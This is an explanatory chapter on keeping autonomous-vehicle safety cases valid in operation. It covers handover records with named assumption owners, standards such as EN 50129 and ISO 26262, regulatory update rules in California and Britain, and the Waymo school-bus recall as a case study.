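Commanders can respect the limits of a drone's test results only if someone has told them what those limits are. The shuttle company has the same problem, with lower stakes. The engineers who wrote its assurance case know that the collision claim depends on clean sensors and quick remote help, but they won't be at the depot at six in the morning to check for either.

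The engineers have to hand over the conditions behind the conclusion as well as the conclusion itself, because an operator who doesn't know the conditions can invalidate the conclusion without noticing. Each assumption of use needs an owner outside the case, a way for that owner to check it, and an action if it fails. For example, "Staff clean the sensors" lacks all three. To supply them, the engineers could write "The depot manager inspects every sensor before opening and keeps back any shuttle with a dirty one."

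The owner also has to know about the job and accept it. In Tan's framework for engineering with AI, every guarantee holds only for inputs that meet declared conditions, and the individual record doesn't cover whether anyone actually supplies such inputs. This division of work is reasonable because a supplier can't inspect a depot it has never visited, but somebody still has to inspect it.

### How Ariane 5 lost an assumption

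On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The inquiry board traced the failure to guidance software reused from Ariane 4.

The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, a format that can't hold values above 32,767. The engineers had identified seven conversions that could overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, reasoning that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times faster. The number overflowed and the backup guidance unit shut down. The main unit, which ran the same software, shut down a fraction of a second later.

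The board found that the guidance unit's specification didn't include Ariane 5's trajectory, and that the source code gave no reason for leaving the conversions unprotected. The engineers had agreed on the assumption behind that choice, but an outside reviewer would have struggled to find it in the documentation. Ariane 4's successful flights provided almost no evidence about how this conversion would behave on a faster rocket.

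One line in a handover record could have stated the highest velocity the software could handle and named someone to compare it with the new trajectory. The same mistake could be made with the shuttle's braking channel, whose 11-metre threshold is long enough at 30 km/h. If a company bought the channel for a 50 km/h bus, the bus would need 24 metres just to brake on a wet road.

### Existing ways to pass conditions on

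EN 50129, the European standard for the safety of electronic railway signalling, requires a supplier's safety case to list its "safety-related application conditions", which are the things that users must do for the case to hold. When another company builds a larger safety case on top of the supplier's, it must either show that it has met each condition or add the condition to its own list.

This makes it hard for a condition to disappear between companies, but the condition can still end up with the wrong company. After conditions have been carried forward several times, an operator might inherit 200 of them, including some that only the original supplier could check. A reviewer should ask whether the last owner of each condition can act on it.

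Under ISO 26262, a supplier can develop a component "out of context", before it knows which vehicle will use the component. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the vehicle, and the vehicle's manufacturer later checks them. If the maker of the shuttle's pedestrian sensor assumed a mounting height of 1.5 metres but the shuttle carries it at 2.2 metres, one of the companies has to change its design or show that the difference doesn't matter.

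Large projects often split an assurance case into modules, such as one for the vehicle and one for its operation. A contract between the modules records which claim in one supports which claim in the other, and under what conditions. The contract can also expose circular dependencies that the team working on either module would not see alone. For example, the vehicle module might rely on depot staff to notice worn brakes, while the operation module relies on the vehicle to warn the staff about them.

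With conditional safety certificates, engineers work out beforehand which guarantees hold under which conditions, and the machine checks those conditions as it runs. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp, of Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, developed the idea for machines that connect to one another in the field. A shuttle might have one guarantee for driving at 30 km/h in daylight and another for continuing to the next stop at 10 km/h when the light fades.

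This works only for conditions the machine can measure. A light sensor can detect dusk, but nothing on the shuttle can detect whether the remote assistant answering its call has finished training. Sensors can also fail, so the shuttle shouldn't rely on a camera alone to detect whether that camera is dirty.

### The shuttle's handover record

*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) proposes six conditions for relying responsibly on software that nobody fully understands: bounded scope with explicit assumptions, inspectable evidence, assigned responsibility, visible unknowns, the ability to act, and upkeep. Dykstra is writing about the security of AI agents, but the list works well as a check on a handover record.

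The shuttle's record incorporates the changes that its reviewer forced. The claim now covers only daylight, and its confidence is 92% instead of 95%.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In passenger service, the fleet of 20 shuttles has at most one injury collision per million kilometres, at 92% confidence. This applies on the mapped 12 km route, in daylight, without snow, and at no more than 30 km/h |
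| Version | Driving software release 1.0, braking channel with an 11-metre threshold, route map dated 1 March |
| Evidence limits | 270,000 km in these conditions without an injury collision or a safety driver. The 92% also depends on 90% prior confidence that the shuttle meets its engineering goal |
| Assumption: sensors are clean | Owner: depot manager. Check: signed inspection before opening. If it fails: keep the shuttle in the depot |
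| Assumption: remote assistants answer 99% of requests within 10 seconds | Owner: head of remote operations. Check: staff count each shift and daily response log. If it fails: run fewer shuttles, or none |
| Assumption: a full shuttle brakes at 4 m/s² or more on a wet road | Owner: maintenance contractor. Check: monthly brake test. If it fails: withdraw the shuttle |
| Assumption: the map matches the street | Owner: route manager. Check: weekly drive and the council's roadworks notices. If it fails: suspend the service until the map is correct |
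| Open doubts | The longer braking threshold may cause more falls among standing passengers. The hazard list may have gaps. The detector missed five of 50 children at dusk, so this doubt reopens if anyone proposes an evening service |
| Not claimed | Safety at dusk or at night, injuries without a collision, protection from deliberate attacks, access for emergency vehicles, lawfulness, or anything about another software release |
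| Recipient | The operator's director of operations |
| Acceptance | The director signs and dates the whole record, and each owner signs for their own assumption. The person who set the 95% target separately accepts 92% |
| Expiry | 90 days after acceptance, or earlier if the company changes anything in the version field or someone withdraws the claim |

The trial has already used up release 1.0's normal 90-day life. To run the service it tested, the company has to keep the release for another 90 days and delay its planned improvements. If one of those improvements fixes a safety fault, the company should install it right away and issue a new record, with whatever confidence the new evidence supports.

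A signature shows that the depot manager accepted the job, not that the sensors are clean. It is still useful because a manager with too few staff to inspect 20 shuttles can refuse to sign, and the company then learns of the shortage before opening day. The route manager can't sign on behalf of the council, which may never have promised to send roadworks notices. The company should either get the council to agree to send them or rely only on the weekly drive.

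### Extracts for each recipient

The certifier, the permitting body and the operator make different decisions, so each needs a different extract. Each should also refuse wording that pre-empts its decision or gives it a duty it can't carry out.

| Recipient | Extract | Wording to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier | "We submit test report 14 on wet braking as evidence for requirement X. It covers release 1.0 with an 11-metre threshold. The vehicle also relies on remote assistants, whom the operator will provide." | "The shuttle complies with the regulation." The certifier has yet to decide this |
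| Permitting body | "The collision claim covers this route in daylight, without snow. The detector missed five of 50 children at dusk, and the service won't run then. The claim doesn't cover access for emergency vehicles." | "The approved vehicle makes the service safe." Vehicle approval doesn't settle how the service will run |
| Operator | "The claim holds only while the four named owners keep their assumptions true. If an owner can't confirm one, take the action listed beside it." | "The operator shall ensure safe use at all times." This gives the operator no condition to check |

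All the extracts should carry the same record number and date. Otherwise the company could tell the certifier that four assistants are on duty and tell the operator that three are enough. An extract can omit details that its reader doesn't need, but not a weakness that would affect the reader's decision. Anyone who receives an extract should be able to ask for the full record.

### Noticing that the claim has failed

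At the limit of one injury collision per million kilometres, the fleet would average 0.18 injury collisions during the 90 days, so a company that waited for injuries would probably learn nothing before the record expired.

A safety performance indicator can give an earlier warning. It is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim, and UL 4600 makes such indicators part of the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt. A dashboard metric becomes such an indicator only when someone writes down which claim it tests and what will happen when it gets worse.

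The shuttle could start with these indicators:

- **Late remote responses.** With four assistants on duty, the fleet should average about one late response a week. Three in one day would happen by chance about once in 2,000 days, so the operator should reduce the fleet that day and find out what changed.
- **Stops by the braking channel.** Each one means that the main software let the shuttle get too close to something. If the trial averaged one per 10,000 km, the fleet should have about 1.4 a week. Five would happen by chance in only about one week in 70, and should trigger an investigation.
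- **Driving outside the stated conditions.** If a shuttle keeps carrying passengers normally after the light falls below the limit, the operator should stop the service. The claim doesn't cover that trip.
- **Injury collisions.** One injury collision should trigger a full reassessment. Using the same two possible collision rates that gave 92%, it would reduce confidence in the claim to about 55%, and a more cautious calculation would reduce it further.

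If the operator investigates every stop by the braking channel, staff may start treating investigations as a formality, but if it waits for 20 stops in a week, it may act too late. The company should choose the thresholds before opening and record any later change, because an operator under pressure will be tempted to raise them.

The data must also reach someone who can withdraw the claim. Manufacturers will have monitoring duties under the UN rules, and California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires quarterly reports on distance driven and immobilised vehicles. If a company replaces its software every 90 days, a quarterly report arrives about once per release. The shuttle's operator should therefore report to the developer at least weekly, and call immediately when an indicator crosses its threshold.

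### What an update does to the evidence and the permit

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against presuming that evidence about one configuration is still valid after a material change. Such changes include new software, new calibration, different communications and changes in how people behave. After each change, the company has to review the case and decide which evidence still applies. Even 1% doubt about whether an update made the shuttle worse could require another 81 days of driving.

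The law draws the line elsewhere. In California, a company with a deployment permit must submit an amended application before it does any of the following:

- changes the level of automation
- adds a type of road
- raises the maximum speed by more than 15 mph
- adds a geographic area
- removes a restriction, such as one on bad weather
- adds a make or model of vehicle
- changes the days or hours of operation

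The company can't deploy the change until the DMV approves it. It must also submit an updated description of its safety case and complete 25,000 test miles, or 10,000 for low-speed vehicles. At the trial's daily distance, the shuttle fleet would need 14 days to drive 25,000 miles or six days to drive 10,000. The law firm Covington notes that companies may have to allow for the delay when they plan changes.

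A software update isn't on the list, although the DMV can immediately suspend a permit if a company deploys autonomous functions it didn't disclose in its application. The table shows that some changes affect the shuttle's technical claim and a California permit very differently.

| Change | Effect on the technical claim | New California application? |
|---|---|---|
| The company retrains the pedestrian detector | Reopens the detection and collision claims | Not by itself |
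| The last trip in June leaves at 5 pm instead of 4 pm | None, because it is still daylight | Yes, if the permit specifies the hours |
| The maximum speed rises from 30 to 50 km/h | Wet braking distance grows from 8.7 to 24 metres | Not for the speed alone, since the increase is about 12 mph |
| The route gains a street outside the approved area | Reopens the route and hazard analysis | Yes |
| The company replaces its remote assistants | Reopens the response-time assumption | No, but it must notify the DMV within 10 business days |

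A company that used the permit rules to decide when to reassess its safety case would study the later trip carefully and skip the retrained detector, and both decisions would be wrong. The California DMV removed the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case because manufacturers must keep refining the case throughout a system's life, but the rules leave most of that work to the manufacturers.

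The permit stays valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the manufacturer gives it up. The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a permit, but can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. It can also immediately suspend vehicles that have an open federal recall related to their automated driving system. To get a restriction lifted, the manufacturer must submit data showing how it dealt with the problem.

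### Britain's yearly fleet assessment

Under the 2024 Act, the minister must set up arrangements to monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles in Great Britain and publish a report every year. The first reporting period is the 12 months starting with the month in which the first authorisation takes effect. If the first authorisation took effect in October 2027, the period would end in September 2028 and the report would follow as soon as practicable.

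According to *Automated vehicles*, the assessment would cover the Act's two aims: authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads should be safer than they would be without those vehicles. It would also cover how consistent the fleet's performance is with the safety principles. The government hasn't decided which measurements to use. Respondents suggested measuring both outcomes, such as collisions, and early warning signs.

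The yearly report will be more useful for policy than for judging one company. Suppose the national fleet has 2,000 vehicles that drive equal distances, and the 20 shuttles injure people at five times the rate of the others. The national injury rate would be only 4% higher than if the shuttles were as safe as the rest. The shuttle company would also have replaced its software about four times by the time the report came out. The report might exclude pilot services, because the government lists their vehicles under the 2018 law instead of authorising them.

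The Act separately requires the minister to have arrangements to identify individual incidents that might justify enforcement, investigate their causes and decide what to do. Regulations can require police forces and highway authorities to report incidents, so the minister needn't rely only on what companies disclose.

Part 1 of the Act, *Regulatory scheme for automated vehicles* (2024), also allows the minister to set requirements that a vehicle must keep meeting to stay authorised. The government expects to use such conditions to make companies keep vehicles up to date and share what they learn from incidents. For example, a condition could require the shuttle company to report every retrained detector, which would fill the gap that California has left.

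### How school buses overturned a claim

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. The events unfolded as follows:

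- **Mid-September 2025:** Waymo deployed the release widely.
- **22 September:** A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo's monitoring found this event, which was later identified as the first.
- **October:** Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation.
- **30 October:** A Waymo safety committee decided to install a fix outside the normal release schedule.
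- **5 to 17 November:** Waymo installed the fix in every affected vehicle.
- **10 December:** Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

Waymo took 38 days from the first known event to decide on the fix, and 56 days to finish installing it. Dykstra proposes measuring "invalidation latency", in effect how long people and systems keep relying on an assumption after it has failed. If a fleet replaces its software every 90 days, a 56-day delay would last for most of a release's life.

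A collision rate would not have revealed the problem, because nobody was hit. The failure disproved a narrower claim, that a car stays stopped until the bus has finished loading. Waymo caught the failure because it was counting how often its cars passed stopped buses. Its Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers do this and still decided on a recall. The narrower claim was false even if Waymo's cars were better than human drivers.

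The violations continued after the fix. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Austin's school district had recorded at least two dozen by January 2026, including at least four after the fix. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that cameras on the buses recorded the Austin violations, so the district didn't have to rely on Waymo's data. Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to run during school pick-up and drop-off. Waymo refused Austin's request, although pausing for those few hours would have removed most of the exposure while engineers checked the fix.

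At least one later violation had a different cause. On 12 January, a car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on (Land Line, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*, 2026). The driving software had correctly stopped the car, but it relied on a person to read the signals. An assumption that covered only assistants' response times would have held throughout.

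On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

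Most of the violations came after the fix, but that period was also much longer. Suppose the faulty release was on the road for nine school weeks before the fix, and the count covered 40 school weeks after it. A fix that removed three-quarters of the violations would still leave slightly more after it than before, even if the fleet hadn't grown. The figures therefore don't show that the fix was useless, only that installing it wasn't enough to restore the claim that Waymo's cars stay stopped for school buses.

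In its recall filing, Waymo states that the fix passed validation and that every vehicle received it, but sets no target for violations afterwards. A shuttle company in the same position should keep the claim withdrawn until the road data support it. If its vehicles met 3,000 stopped school buses a week, it would need ten weeks without a violation to show, at 95% confidence, that they pass no more than one in 10,000.

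Waymo has since recalled its software over flooded lanes on higher-speed roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) and over freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). A company that looked less carefully would find fewer faults, so a long recall list doesn't necessarily mean a company is worse. Each of these recalls identifies a situation that other developers should check in their own assurance cases.

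### Can a case keep up with the software?

Some engineers object that frequent updates make any fixed assurance case out of date. If an independent review takes 60 days and a shuttle company replaces its software every 90, the reviewers' opinion applies to the current release for only 30 days. If the company updates every month, each release is replaced before its review is finished. The case then describes software the vehicle no longer runs, and people may trust the vehicle more than they would if it had no case.

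One way to keep the claim valid is to update the assurance case along with the system. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a framework that attaches monitors to the assumptions in the argument. If the system detects that an assumption has failed, the framework reopens the claim that depends on it and attaches the log of the failure. Other monitors track a confidence score for each claim and reopen the claim if the score falls below a threshold, such as 0.95.

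After an update, the engineers collect the changes, logs, incident reports and reopened claims. They sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. To decide which to address first, they weigh the effort of gathering new evidence against each claim's importance to safety. Software can rerun a proof that takes little compute, while people review the more difficult claims.

If the braking channel repeatedly stopped the shuttle near the school, the engineers might need to re-examine the claim that the detector spots children in time. They would see which other claims depended on it without searching 500 pages, and they could restrict the service near the school that afternoon.

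This seems better than rewriting the case once a year, but Abeywickrama and colleagues haven't yet built the monitoring and update stages. They cite a survey that found that maintaining safety cases is still largely manual, costly and prone to error, and that analyses of a change tend to overstate its effects. If every update marks most of the case as uncertain, engineers will soon ignore the marks.

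An analysis can also miss a claim that a change has undermined. Waymo changed how its cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and the failure appeared in a feature for getting out of the way of buses. Software that followed only the documented links between claims could easily have left the school-bus claim marked valid. The monitors have a similar weakness, because they check only the assumptions that someone wrote down. The confidence scores are no more reliable than the methods for calculating them, which have produced some very strange results.

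A computer can rebuild the shuttle's argument in a minute and rerun the braking proof overnight, but the shuttles can't drive 240,000 km that quickly. The company can reduce this problem by keeping its braking channel unchanged, updating less often, and trying each release on two shuttles before installing it on all 20.

Nobody has worked out how recipients should accept a case that changes every day. The operator's director can't sign a new record each morning, and a permitting body can't reread the case after every update. The company could agree with them in advance which changes it may make alone, which require notice, and which require a new signature. The school-bus failure shows how hard that list is to write, since a change to prediction software might well have looked like one the company could make alone.
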